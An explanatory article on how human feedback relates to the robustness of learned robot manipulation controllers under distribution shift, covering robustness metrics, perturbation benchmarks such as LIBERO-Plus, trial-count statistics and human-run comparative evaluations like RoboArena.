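# Human feedback and the robustness of learned robot controllers

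## What is a learned robot controller, and why do new conditions break it?

A learned robot controller is a program that turns a robot's camera images and joint readings into motor commands. Its behaviour comes from training data, where older controllers followed rules that an engineer wrote by hand. Roboticists usually call it a policy. Controllers of this kind can now fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. They do best in places that resemble the ones their data came from, and a new room, lamp, table or gripper can cut their success rate sharply. How well a controller keeps succeeding under such changes is its robustness. Human feedback may be one way to raise it: people try the robot out in varied places, judge its attempts, disturb it, or take over when it goes wrong. (Control engineers use "feedback" for the sensor signals with which a machine regulates its own motion. Here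 the word always means something that a person supplies.)

A robot arm that learned to place cups on saucers in one kitchen may fail in a second kitchen with a darker counter, a lower table, a window behind the sink and mugs it has never handled. A person putting down a cup would hardly notice these differences, but they can affect the robot because of the input its controller receives and the way the controller learned.

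### Inputs, outputs and training

*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a large controller of the current type. It receives images from three cameras, one between the robot's two arms and one on each wrist, together with the positions of the joints and grippers and a written instruction. It returns target joint angles and gripper commands, 50 per second, in short batches. Formally, the controller is a probability distribution π(a | o, ℓ) over actions a, given an observation o and an instruction ℓ. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separates this step from the planning above it and from the motor loop below it, which converts each target into joint position, velocity or torque commands. The network has to infer the height of the table and the distance to the cup from the images, because no input gives them directly. Its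 actions can therefore come to depend on anything in the images that happened to accompany success in the first kitchen, including the colour of the counter.

In imitation learning, people first perform the task, either by steering the robot remotely or by using a hand-held gripper that records their motion. The recording pairs the sensor readings at each moment with the person's action. Training then adjusts the network until its output for each recorded observation is close to the recorded action. Nobody has to define success in numbers, but the controller can at best match its demonstrators, as Amin and colleagues point out. Its errors also compound over the course of a task, and theorists have derived bounds on how fast. The data include only situations the demonstrators encountered, so if none of them ever knocked a cup over, the controller has no example of how to pick one up off its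 side.

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. After each step the controller receives a number, the reward, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward over an attempt, J(π) = E[Σ r_t]. Amin and colleagues use a reward that fits almost any task: −1 for every step, 0 for the last step of a successful attempt, and a large penalty for the last step of a failed one, so quick successes score highest. The data are the robot's own attempts, or rollouts, so they include its mistakes and their consequences. Learning this way can require a great many attempts. *Never Stop Learning* (Julian, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) started from a grasping controller trained on 580,000 stored grasp attempts and another 28,000 live ones.

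Vision-language-action models differ from other learned controllers in their size and starting point. Developers take a network that already relates pictures to text, add a part that generates motion, and train the result on recordings from many tasks and robots. They can train it by imitation, reinforcement or both. Amin and colleagues used tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. One network can then follow many written instructions, and the web data it was first trained on already show what a mug looks like.

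### Four sources of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in a controller's training data and those it meets in use. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) defines a task as a probability distribution over starting states, an instruction and a test of success. A change to the task is visual if it alters the first camera images, semantic if it alters the instruction, and behavioural if an expert would now have to act differently. One change can be several of these at once. The darker counter in the second kitchen is only a visual change, so the robot should act as before. The lower table is both a visual and a behavioural change, because it alters the images and the height at which the hand should open.

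These definitions compare how two tasks start. A controller can also reach unfamiliar states when nothing around it has changed, which is called self-caused drift. This can happen even in the first kitchen on the first day. For example, the hand may arrive a centimetre to the left of where any demonstrator's hand ever was. The wrist camera then records an image slightly unlike the training images, so the next command is slightly worse and the hand moves further off.

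*Diffusion Meets DAgger* (2024) gives an idea of how much drift lowers success on a task with real cups. The researchers took 1,447 public demonstrations of placing a cup on a saucer, recorded in 30 locations. They trained one controller to imitate the demonstrations and another on the same data plus synthetic examples of off-course positions. In the researchers' own lab, which was not in the data, the first controller succeeded in 16% of attempts and the second in 64%. The first often failed to touch the cup or its handle, so it never turned the cup the right way round. Its low success rate reflects both drift and unfamiliar surroundings, but the synthetic examples added only off-course positions, not new rooms.

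New conditions can come from changed surroundings, such as different lighting, objects, camera positions, floors or people. *Universal Manipulation Interface* (2024), the source of the public cup demonstrations, also reports the closest real counterpart to the two kitchens. A controller trained on demonstrations from a single lab scored 0 out of 20 at a café table and on a black water fountain; the arm did not even move towards the cup. A controller trained on demonstrations from 30 homes, offices, restaurants and outdoor spots scored 43 out of 60 in the same two places. Both used a vision network with general pretraining on images, so that pretraining alone was not enough to make the skill work there. The 16% in the other lab came from the same public demonstrations, which is a reason not to treat a success rate as a fixed property of a dataset. *DexWild* (2025) reports a less severe fall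 for controllers trained only on robot data, from 64.7% in the rooms where the data was collected to 28.5% and 22.0% in two groups of new rooms.

Controllers vary widely in which changes harm them. The grasping controller of Julian and colleagues succeeded 86% of the time, and ordinary household lamps or a plain new surface colour made no difference. A halogen lamp level with the work surface cut its success rate to 31%. A checkerboard on the bottom of the workspace cut it to 50%, because the gripper often went for the edges of the squares. The researchers had deliberately made the changes more severe until performance broke, so these figures are a poor guide to performance in everyday conditions. More recent general-purpose controllers appear less sensitive to such changes. In the simulations of *RoboLab* (2026), they kept 90–100% success under altered lighting and lost under 5% with new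 backgrounds.

Geometry may be the harder part. In *Gated Memory Policy* (2026), a controller tested in six unfamiliar places tended to misjudge the height of a fountain's surface and drop the cup too early. When the change happens also matters. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), a set of simulated tests, contains 84 cases in which a controller coped with a camera that had been moved before the task started but failed when the camera moved halfway through.

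The task or instruction can change while the room stays the same. Gao and colleagues start from the task of putting a carrot on a plate. Asking for "the orange object" instead changes only the words, while asking for the carrot to be put in the sink also changes the motion. In their tests, open-source vision-language-action models often struggled with changed instructions, despite having been trained on large amounts of web text. Part of this problem is separate from robustness. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a household robot that, however thorough its pretraining, still has to learn where its new owners keep things. Similarly, someone has to tell the robot if the people in the second kitchen want their mugs upside down on a rack.

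Finally, the move may leave the robot slightly different. Gripper pads wear, calibration drifts, and joints stop moving exactly as commanded. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) tests 11 such hardware changes in simulation, including moved cameras. Small offsets matter most when a controller outputs absolute joint angles. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) gives the example of robots with different joint zero points, where the same image is paired with a target of 30° in one robot's recordings and 34° in another's. A controller that learns from both may output either. If the controller predicts the change in angle instead, the offset doesn't affect the command.

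*Self-Adaptive VLA for Robust Robot Deployment* (2026) describes a worse fault. Wear can shift the zero point of an encoder, the sensor that measures a joint's angle. The encoder's readings then look the same as they did in training even though the arm is in a different position, and only the camera images show the difference.

A physical fault in the robot can also cause drift. In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (2026), researchers locked a joint for a number of steps and then released it. The arm worked normally again after the release, but the longer the lock had lasted, the less often the controller finished the task, because the fault had moved the robot into states far from the controller's training data.

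### What people can contribute

Human feedback comes in at least six forms. The cup robot can serve for all of them.

| Feedback | Example | What the learner gets | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 60 out of 100: the cup came up, then landed beside the saucer | How far the attempt got | Which motion caused the shortfall |
| Success label | Failed | Whether the whole attempt met the goal | When and why it failed; a near miss counts the same as a disaster |
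| Preference | The later attempt was better | An order between two attempts | Whether either was any good |
| Written comment | "It let go too high above the counter" | A reason, often with a feature of the scene | The motor commands that would have been right |
| Correction | A person takes the controls and lowers the hand | Better actions from a state the robot had reached | What to do where nobody stepped in |
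| Physical disturbance | A person pushes the saucer aside during the attempt | A state that might not have come up otherwise | Whether the response was good, and what a better one would be |

People often give several forms of feedback together. In *RoboArena* (2025), Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues ask evaluators at seven universities to watch two controllers attempt the same task on a real robot, score each from 0 to 100, choose the better one and write down why. Such comments hold the most detail but seldom include instructions. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), 104 pairs of people played a game in which one taught the other by text message. Praise or criticism appeared in 63% of the rounds, descriptions such as "these are good" in 34%, and direct instructions in 6%. A person who corrects the robot by taking over does show it which action to take, but Amin and colleagues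 warn that taking over disrupts the robot's run, that even experts do it unevenly, and that it does little to improve subtler qualities such as overall speed.

Reinforcement learning needs more attempts than a person can watch, so researchers often train a reward model, a second network that predicts the person's judgement and stands in for it. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) shows how to train one on different types of feedback. For a rating, training moves the model's total reward for a clip towards the score the person gave. For a comparison, it pushes the total for the preferred clip above the total for the other. A correction counts as a comparison in which the corrected motion is preferred. The feedback was synthetic, computed from the true reward, so the experiments test the training method but not how well it would work with feedback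 from real people.

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ(score A − score B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the model predicts that people choose A about 73% of the time. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied this model to pairs of video clips one to two seconds long in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. A clip's score was the sum of the predicted rewards over its steps, and training adjusted those rewards to best explain the recorded choices. They compare the scores to Elo points in chess, where the difference between two players' points also gives the chance of a win. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score changes none of them. Even many preferences among bad attempts will therefore only rank the attempts, without showing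 that they were all bad.

The formula also assumes that every comparison takes place under the same conditions. Atreya and colleagues reject this assumption for robots in varied places, because two controllers look alike on a very easy or very hard task even if one is more skilled. They add terms for the difficulty of a task and for how well each controller does on particular kinds of task. For the cup robot, their method would not simply pool preferences from the two kitchens.

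### Supplying situations, supplying judgements

A person can put the robot into situations that its data lack, and can also judge or improve what it does in a situation. Carrying the arm to the second kitchen or pushing the saucer only creates a new situation, while scoring old videos from the first kitchen only judges what the robot has already done. A person who takes over in the second kitchen, just as the hand opens too high, does both.

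To handle changed surroundings, a robot needs training in new situations, as the 30 locations in *Universal Manipulation Interface* suggest. Those situations must also come with something to learn from, which was demonstrations in that work but may be a success label elsewhere. The same work includes a dish-washing robot that must start again when somebody adds ketchup to a plate during or after washing, and its training data contained demonstrations of that recovery.

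Judgements made in a familiar place can make the robot neater and faster there and clarify what its owners want, but they contain no information about black counters. They might still help somewhat in the second kitchen, since a firmer grasp leaves more room for error, but this can only be settled by experiment. Corrections address drift caused by the controller itself almost by definition, because they start from states it reached through its own errors. Whether they also help with changed surroundings depends on where the robot was when the person made them.

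A controller can adapt to some changes in the robot's body without human feedback. In *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors*, Lee, Baek and colleagues (2026) update the controller during operation using the difference between the motion it commanded and the motion the arm made, without rewards or labels. Average success rose by more than 30 percentage points on each of two physical arms. But a comparison that relied on joint readings would miss the error from a wrongly zeroed encoder, which a person would notice on seeing the arm put a cup down beside its saucer.

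## How is robustness to new conditions measured?

To measure robustness, researchers run a controller in conditions like those of its training data, change something, and run it again. This gives two success rates, s₀ before the change and s₁ after it. Papers report them in three ways:

- Success under shift is s₁ itself, the success rate in the new conditions.
- The drop is s₀ − s₁, in percentage points.
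- The share retained is s₁ / s₀, the part of the original success that survives the change.

Which of two controllers is more robust can depend on the measure used. *DexRoam* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested two controllers on a wheeled, two-armed robot that had to fetch a can of chips and put it in a tray, then repeated the test against an unfamiliar background. One controller had learned only from robot demonstrations, while the other had also learned from recordings of people doing the task with their own hands.

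| Training data | Original scene | New scene | Drop | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot demonstrations only | 50% | 20% | 30 points | 40% |
| Robot and human demonstrations | 90% | 55% | 35 points | 61% |

Zhou and colleagues write that training with human data "degrades far less". That is true of the share retained, but the same controller lost more points, and its failure rate more than quadrupled. (*DexRoam* varies human demonstrations, not human feedback, so it is no evidence about feedback either way.)

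Success under shift matters most to the robot's owner, because a robot that succeeds 55% of the time in a new room is better than one that succeeds 20% of the time, however well each did before the move. The drop in success rate makes weak controllers look more robust than they are, because one that succeeds 10% of the time cannot lose more than 10 points. The share retained corrects for this, but it is erratic when the original success rate, s₀, is small and undefined when s₀ is zero. If a paper reports the success rates before and after the shift, readers can calculate the drop and, where it is defined, the share retained.

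### Changing one thing at a time

A perturbation benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, usually simulated, with a list of changes to apply to them. When researchers change only one factor, they can attribute any fall in success to that factor.

*THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tests controllers on 20 simulated tasks while varying 14 factors, including the colour, texture and size of objects, lighting, clutter, camera position, friction and mass. Controllers learned from 100 demonstrations per task without any of these changes, then attempted each task 25 times under each change. Success fell by 30–50% across the factors, and by at least 75% when all of them were applied together. The benchmark's leaderboard ranks controllers by percentage change in success, which gives the same order as ranking them by the share of success they retain.

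Success can fall because the new conditions are unfamiliar or because they make the task harder. Pumacay and colleagues tried to separate the two for a controller called PerAct, which succeeded in 34.5% of attempts in the original scenes and 6.4% with every change applied. When they trained it on demonstrations that already contained the changes, success in the changed scenes rose by 21.1 points, to 27.5%. So unfamiliarity accounts for about three quarters of the loss. The other 7 points may come from harder scenes, or from having to learn more variety from the same number of demonstrations.

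They also rebuilt four of the tasks for a real arm, using 3D-printed objects. Real and simulated success rates correlated across matching changes, with an R² of 0.614. They agreed closely for clutter and table colour, but less closely for camera position and the colour of the handled object. Ranking factors in simulation therefore gives a reasonable first guess at which ones matter most for a real robot, but the real robot still has to be tested.

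Many current benchmarks build on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks on which recent controllers score close to 100%. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) expands these tasks into 10,030 variants covering seven factors. The table shows success rates for OpenVLA-OFT, an open-source vision-language-action model, before and after Fei and colleagues trained it further on more than 20,000 successful runs in varied scenes. The last column shows success rates for π0.5, a newer model from the company Physical Intelligence, taken from *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (2026).

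| Factor changed | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT with varied training | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 55.6% | 92.8% | 60.7% |
| Robot's starting pose | 21.7% | 30.3% | 83.2% |
| Wording of instruction | 81.0% | 85.8% | 85.2% |
| Lighting | 92.7% | 94.9% | 95.5% |
| Background | 91.0% | 93.9% | 97.0% |
| Image noise | 78.6% | 89.3% | 85.9% |
| Object layout | 68.7% | 77.6% | 85.2% |
| All variants | 67.9% | 79.5% | 84.7% |

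Changes in lighting and background do little harm to any of the three models. Unfamiliar starting poses are the worst problem for OpenVLA-OFT. They affect π0.5 much less, but moved cameras still cause it trouble.

Other recent totals include 69.2% in *Leap-VLA* (2026), 80.0% in *RoboSeed* (2026), 82.5% in *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) and 85.0% in *Ontology-Grounded World Models for Failure Diagnosis and Closed-Loop Repair* (2026). Small differences between papers mean little. *Flex-π* (2026) reports that the released LIBERO-Plus code added labels for the camera position or starting pose to instructions that should have stayed the same, so scores depend partly on whether a team corrected this. Some systems were also trained on LIBERO-Plus scenes, and *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) rightly marks these systems in its comparison.

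A controller can also score well on a robustness test because it ignores the input being varied. OpenVLA-OFT coped well with reworded instructions, but much of this apparent robustness came from ignoring them. When Fei and colleagues gave it blank instructions, its success rate hardly changed on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks. When they named a different object in the same scene, it tended to go for the original object, and its success rate fell nearly to zero.

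*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) makes such checks part of the benchmark. It restyles the objects, swaps their positions, rewords the instruction, or sets a new task in a familiar scene. The usual protocol, which *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) follows, is 200 attempts per type of change in each group of tasks. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) lists π0.5 at about 96% with restyled objects or reworded instructions, 20.8% with swapped positions, and 0.75% on new tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* attributes scores above 90% on the original tasks largely to memorization. *AgenticRoboRL* nevertheless lists a system that uses the coding agent Claude Code at an average of 82.4% on LIBERO-PRO.

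Comparisons between factors depend on how large each change is, and a camera angle and a lamp colour have no common unit. Fei and colleagues sorted their variants into five levels of difficulty according to how often four existing controllers succeeded on them. The success rate of the controller in *Leap-VLA* falls from 80.4% on the easiest level to 53.3% on the hardest. Success doesn't always fall as a change becomes more severe. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), one controller's success fell from 63% to 46% to 29% as the camera shift became more severe, but rose from 72% to 78.5% to 81.5% as the distracting objects became more severe.

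### Changes during a run

In the benchmarks above, the change is in place before the robot moves. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (October 2026) includes 22 changes of that kind and adds 20 that happen during the run. The target may move, an obstacle may appear, the camera may fail, or commands may arrive late. Without any change, the 17 controllers tested on eight LIBERO tasks succeeded between 63.8% and 98.5% of the time. Their average success rates fell to 33.9–71.2% with changes made beforehand and to 35.3–81.8% with changes made during the run. The mean drop for changes during the run was 26.5 percentage points.

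These results also show that the drop can be misleading. With changes made beforehand, π0, an older relative of π0.5, had the smallest drop of all 17 controllers, at 25.1 points, but it fell from 63.8% to only 38.6%. The best controller in these conditions, MolmoAct2, lost 26.0 points and ended at 71.2%.

A controller's success rate when conditions change before a run is a poor predictor of its success rate when they change during it. A controller called LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7% of attempts when the place where it had to put the object moved before the run, and in 29.2% when it moved during the run. With camera changes, it succeeded in 6.3% of attempts when the change came before the run and 60.8% when it came during the run. The 84 camera cases in *LIBERO-MAX* showed the opposite pattern. LingBot-VA may have done better with camera changes during the run because it had a familiar view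 for the first part of the task.

The researchers also froze the camera image for a short period around each disturbance, to measure how much controllers gained from seeing the change. A controller that adapts well should gain more from live images after a disturbance than in an ordinary run. All five controllers gained less after a disturbance on average, by between 4.1 points for π0.5 and 19.8 points for OpenVLA-OFT. Live images still had some value, since OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 5.4% of attempts with live images and in none with frozen ones when the target object moved.

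They then tested three simple responses to a disturbance on the same five controllers. Pausing raised average success by 18.9 to 28.1 points for four of them but lowered it by 15.7 points for OpenVLA-OFT. Returning the arm to its earlier pose changed little for those four and lowered OpenVLA-OFT's average success by 31.6 points. Adding retries lowered average success for all five, by 16.8 to 40.8 points. But each retry replayed motor commands from an undisturbed run, so the arm repeated motions that suited the old scene. The result is therefore not evidence against letting a controller observe the scene again and make a fresh attempt.

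Tests of single changes probably overstate how well a robot will do in a new kitchen, where the counter, light, camera angle and mugs all change at once. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, π0.5 scored 70.0% under one change and 92.5% under another. If the two changes caused failures independently, it would have scored about 65% under both together, but it scored 12.5%. The other four controllers scored between 9.2% and 12.9% on the same pair. Since 12.5% is one task in eight, the combination may have made seven of the eight tasks nearly impossible for all five controllers. Fei and colleagues found a milder version of this effect in OpenVLA-OFT, whose success under pairs of changes was consistently lower than independence would predict.

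### How many trials are enough?

Simulation makes it easy to run many trials. The 80.0% success rate in *RoboSeed* comes from 8,027 successes in 10,030 attempts, so chance alone would shift it by less than one percentage point either way. On a real robot, someone has to reset the scene after every attempt, so 20 trials per condition is common.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 13 of 20 trials, or 65%. The exact 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 41% to 85%. At a true rate of 41%, 13 or more successes would turn up only about 2.5% of the time, and at 85%, 13 or fewer would be just as rare. The Wilson interval, a common approximation, is slightly narrower, at 43% to 82%. An, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy*, draw Wilson intervals around their real-robot results, each based on 20 trials. (The feedback in their title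 comes from the robot's own observations.)

This uncertainty affects *DexRoam* too. If its background test used 20 trials per condition, as the main experiments did, the 5-point difference between the two drops has a 95% margin of error of about 38 points either way. The difference in share retained could also easily be due to chance. Only the success rates under shift, 11 of 20 against 4 of 20, give some evidence of a real difference (p just under 0.05).

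A robot that succeeds in all 100 trials may still fail about 3% of the time. If a robot fails with probability p, the chance of 100 successes in a row is (1 − p)^100, which equals 0.05 when p ≈ 0.03. At that rate, a robot that handles 50 cups a day would fail once or twice a day.

Comparing two controllers takes more trials still, because both success rates are uncertain. The usual estimate of the number needed for each controller is

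n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of declaring a difference between two equally good controllers at 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For true success rates of 60% and 75%, the formula gives about 150 trials per controller. With 20 trials each, the chance of detecting that difference is less than one in five. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of trials needed.

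Running both controllers from the same starting scenes can reduce the number of trials needed. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) uses 1,506 shared LIBERO-Plus tasks and counts those on which only one of two controllers succeeds. If the controllers were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that succeeded on such a task. For one underlying model, the new method alone succeeded on 71 tasks with camera changes and the baseline alone on 9, a difference that chance cannot plausibly explain. For another model the counts were 31 and 28, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Researchers can also pair trials on real robots by alternating the controllers and resetting the objects to the same marks, and *RoboArena* uses paired side-by-side comparisons.

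More trials in the same room do not show how a robot will do in other rooms. If a robot has 20 trials in each of five new kitchens, with success rates of 90%, 90%, 80%, 40% and 20%, its average is 64%. The standard error of that average is about 5 percentage points if the 100 trials are treated as interchangeable, but about 14 if the kitchens are treated as a sample of all kitchens. Only testing in more kitchens can reduce the larger error much. Results can also vary by chance between training runs. Pumacay and colleagues trained each controller once, as is common, and a second run with a different random seed might have scored differently.

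### What a fair test of feedback requires

A fair test of a robot trained with human feedback uses conditions that appeared in neither its original training data nor the feedback. Suppose a robot is trained in one kitchen, and a person then takes over from it in a second kitchen to correct its mistakes. Those corrections make the second kitchen part of the training data, so a fair test requires a third. If researchers use success rates in the third kitchen to choose the best of several versions, they need a fourth kitchen to test the version they chose.

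Measured robustness also depends on how different the new conditions are. The varied training that raised OpenVLA-OFT's total on LIBERO-Plus by 11.6 points made no difference on *LIBERO-Pro2.0*. With changes made beforehand, the ordinary version scored 59.3% on that benchmark and the version with varied training scored 59.2%. Testing only on LIBERO-Plus would have made the gain seem much more general than it was.

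*LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports a training experiment with ten example runs for each of eight tasks and five kinds of change. The training raised π0.5's average on other tasks from 47.9% to 70.1%. However, the kinds of change were the same in training and testing, and more than two thirds of the gain came from obstacles in the robot's path. The experiment therefore shows that a robot can apply what it has learned about a change to new tasks, but it doesn't show how the robot would handle a new kind of change.

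The test also needs a baseline, a controller trained without the feedback that attempts the same tasks in the same changed conditions. Without one, a feedback-trained robot's 70% score in the third kitchen could mean that it learned something useful or that the kitchen was easy. Ideally, the baseline also gets the same amount of extra data and robot time, as in matched-budget comparisons. Both controllers should also run in the original conditions, because those scores are needed to calculate the drop in performance and the share retained.

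Finally, researchers need enough trials to detect the expected gain. If they expect feedback to raise the cup robot's success rate in unfamiliar kitchens from 60% to 75%, they need about 150 attempts with each controller, spread over as many kitchens as they can get access to.

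## What do human evaluators find that fixed tests miss?

A fixed test contains only the conditions its designers thought of. A robot that handles every change in LIBERO-Plus and *THE COLOSSEUM* may still fail at a task that neither benchmark includes. Another approach is to let people choose the place and the task, and then to combine their verdicts. *RoboArena*, a project by Atreya and colleagues at seven universities, is the best-known attempt at this. All its evaluators used the same type of robot arm on a movable table.

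### How a comparison works

Each comparison has four steps:

1. The evaluator asks a central server for two controllers. The server picks them at random and returns only their network addresses, so the evaluator doesn't know which ones they are.
2. The evaluator sets up a scene, for example by wheeling the robot to another spot and changing the objects in front of it, and types an instruction.
3. The first controller attempts the task until it finishes or runs out of time. The evaluator then puts everything back as closely as possible and runs the second controller.
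4. The evaluator records a progress score for each attempt, a preference and a written reason.

Conditions have to match only within each pair, so an evaluator in Montreal doesn't have to reproduce a tabletop in Berkeley. This lets evaluators use far more scenes than a standardised test could.

The experiment covered seven controllers, all the public ones known to work on this arm in new places without further training. Evaluators made 612 pairwise comparisons. After each one, they ran the other five controllers on the same task and scored them, making 612 × 7 = 4,284 rollouts in total. The reference ranking ordered the controllers by their average progress scores across these rollouts.

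The experiment used the evaluators' verdicts to rank the seven controllers, not to train them, so the controllers did not change. The results can therefore show how well people find weaknesses, but they are not evidence that finding weaknesses makes a controller more robust.

### Turning preferences into a ranking

In the ranking model of Atreya and colleagues, each controller still has a Bradley–Terry score, here called its ability θ. The model also assumes that every comparison belongs to one of several hidden groups of tasks, and that one controller beats another when it solves the task and the other does not:

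P(A beats B) = Σ_t ν_t · σ(θ_A + ψ_A,t − τ_t) · [1 − σ(θ_B + ψ_B,t − τ_t)]

Here ν_t is the share of comparisons in group t, τ_t is the difficulty of that group, and ψ_A,t adjusts for how well controller A does on that group in particular. Another term allows for ties.

Suppose A's ability is 1, B's is 0, and neither has any adjustment. On a task of difficulty 0.5, A succeeds while B fails 39% of the time, and B succeeds while A fails 14% of the time. On a task of difficulty 5, those figures fall to 1.8% and 0.7%, because both controllers nearly always fail. But when exactly one of them succeeds, it is A in 73% of cases on either task, as in the plain Bradley–Terry model. Difficulty therefore changes how often a comparison separates the two controllers, but not which one it favours. Only the adjustments can reverse the order. If A had an adjustment of −2 on cloth tasks, B would win 73% of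 the decisive comparisons there.

An algorithm estimates these numbers from the preferences. It starts with a guess, works out how likely each comparison is to belong to each group, changes the abilities, difficulties and adjustments to fit the recorded choices better, and repeats. With the default of 60 groups, seven controllers have 420 adjustments, which is a lot to estimate from 612 comparisons. A penalty pulls the adjustments towards zero to limit the fitting of noise, but any single adjustment is still weak evidence. The groups also have no names, so evidence that a controller is bad with cloth has to come from the evaluators' comments rather than the ranking.

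This model came closer to the reference ranking than plain Bradley–Terry did. Simply averaging the progress scores from the comparisons also worked well.

### What the evaluators noticed

In 11% of comparisons, the evaluator's preference did not match the progress scores. The evaluator either preferred one of two controllers with the same score or preferred the one with the lower score. In one case, both controllers closed a drawer most of the way. The evaluator preferred the one that went straight to the drawer, because the other had first turned aside to some plastic food. In another case, both almost solved the task, but the evaluator thought one had moved decisively and the other had come close by luck after several tries.

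A success rate would treat the two attempts in each pair as equal. The comments could matter for robustness, since a controller that succeeds by luck or drifts towards nearby objects has less margin for error when conditions get harder. But preferences are less uniform than scores. Atreya and colleagues let evaluators decide what made one attempt better, so one person may have rewarded speed and another neatness.

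The most consistent failures depended more on the task than on the surroundings. Controllers did fairly well at picking things up, pushing them and opening or closing simple objects, but struggled with tools, cloth, precise alignment and instructions with several steps. They often froze or got only partway through a wiping or folding motion. Atreya and colleagues list working under varied lighting, viewpoints and backgrounds among the controllers' main strengths. This agrees with the LIBERO-Plus results for lighting and background, but not for moved cameras. The human evaluations are weaker evidence on this point than the simulated tests, because evaluators did not repeat the same task in bright and dim light.

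A language model used the evaluators' comments and scores to write a more detailed report on each controller. The strongest of the seven was π0-FAST, a relative of π0 that produces its movements as a sequence of discrete codes. According to its report, it sometimes carried an object to the right place but never let go. When told to place a carrot and then fold a towel, it dropped the towel without folding it. When an evaluator asked it to do absolutely nothing, it moved anyway. A test designer could easily add that last instruction to a benchmark, but only if they thought of it.

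The same report describes worse performance in dim light, which qualifies the general finding about lighting. It gives only two examples, a task with a cup and one with toy ducks. Atreya and colleagues checked the report's comparisons with other controllers against the recorded win rates, which supported the claims for most types of task, but this check did not cover the remark about dim light.

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a larger project, found more severe limits. Up to 30 full-time operators tested several types of robot in homes, offices, libraries, parks, food courts and factories, collecting 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites. Five of the eight systems were vision-language-action models, and the other three were general AI models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7). Operators chose their own tasks and rated their difficulty from 1 to 10. The success rate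 was 30.7% on tasks rated 1 to 4 and 0.4% on tasks rated 9 or 10. No system succeeded in more than 13% of its attempts in any of the six task categories.

These low rates don't isolate the effect of unfamiliar places. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that difficult tasks may have been more common at some sites or on some robots. The study also had no matching set of attempts in familiar surroundings.

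### How much can the evaluators cover?

If 1% of scenes have some condition, such as a mirror behind the objects, the chance that n independent scenes include it at least once is 1 − 0.99^n. The conventional test that Atreya and colleagues used for comparison has 44 episodes per controller, which gives a 36% chance. With 612 scenes, the chance is 99.8%.

Even 36% is too high, because the 44 episodes cover only 17 tasks. If each task had one fixed setup, the chance over 17 independent scenes would be 16%. In ordinary use, *RoboArena* also runs only two controllers per scene. With seven controllers and 612 comparisons, each controller would run in about 175 scenes and have an 83% chance of meeting the condition. In the 2025 experiment, all seven ran in every scene, but only because evaluators did extra rollouts for the reference ranking.

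Real scenes are not independent either. An evaluator who makes 80 comparisons probably reuses the same room, box of toys and ideas about what makes a good task. People in robotics laboratories may also favour tasks that a robot has some chance of doing. The table shows three ways a condition could make up 1% of scenes overall and, in each case, how likely it is that seven laboratories with about 87 comparisons each would include it.

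| Where the condition occurs | Chance of seeing it at least once |
|---|---|
| In 1% of scenes at every laboratory | 99.8% |
| In 10% of scenes at one laboratory in ten | 52% |
| In every scene at one laboratory in 100 | 7% |

Adding laboratories would change the last two figures, but adding comparisons at the same seven would hardly affect them. If the 124 sites in *RoboColosseum* were a random sample of all sites, using them would raise the 7% to 71%. They are not a random sample, since the network consists of campuses and industrial buildings in Singapore, homes in Malaysia and factories in China.

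Atreya and colleagues encouraged variety, and evaluators often changed the lighting, camera position, tablecloth and objects even when the robot stayed in place. The true coverage may therefore be close to the first row for a tablecloth pattern, but it is probably closer to the last row for something built into the room, such as large windows.

Evaluators can also encounter a condition without noticing that it causes failures. In 612 scenes, a condition present in 1% of scenes should appear about six times. If it halved a controller's success rate from 60% to 30%, the controller would succeed in about two of those six scenes instead of three or four, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Written comments can help because an evaluator who sees the arm reach for a reflection can report it after one attempt.

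### Does this beat a fixed test?

Atreya and colleagues report that their rankings were more accurate than those from the conventional test, and that about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. Those comparisons take about 200 rollouts, while running 44 episodes for each of seven controllers takes 308.

But "accurate" here means close to the reference ranking, which came from *RoboArena*'s own tasks, in the same scenes and with the same evaluators. The comparisons also supplied 1,224 of the reference ranking's 4,284 rollouts, or 29%. Only *RoboArena* was therefore judged on tasks it contained, which would favour it even if neither test were better at predicting performance somewhere new.

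The reference ranking is still defensible, because hundreds of instructions in dozens of scenes represent general use better than 17 tasks do. A fairer experiment would produce one ranking from some of the universities and another from the fixed test, then check which better predicts results at the remaining universities.

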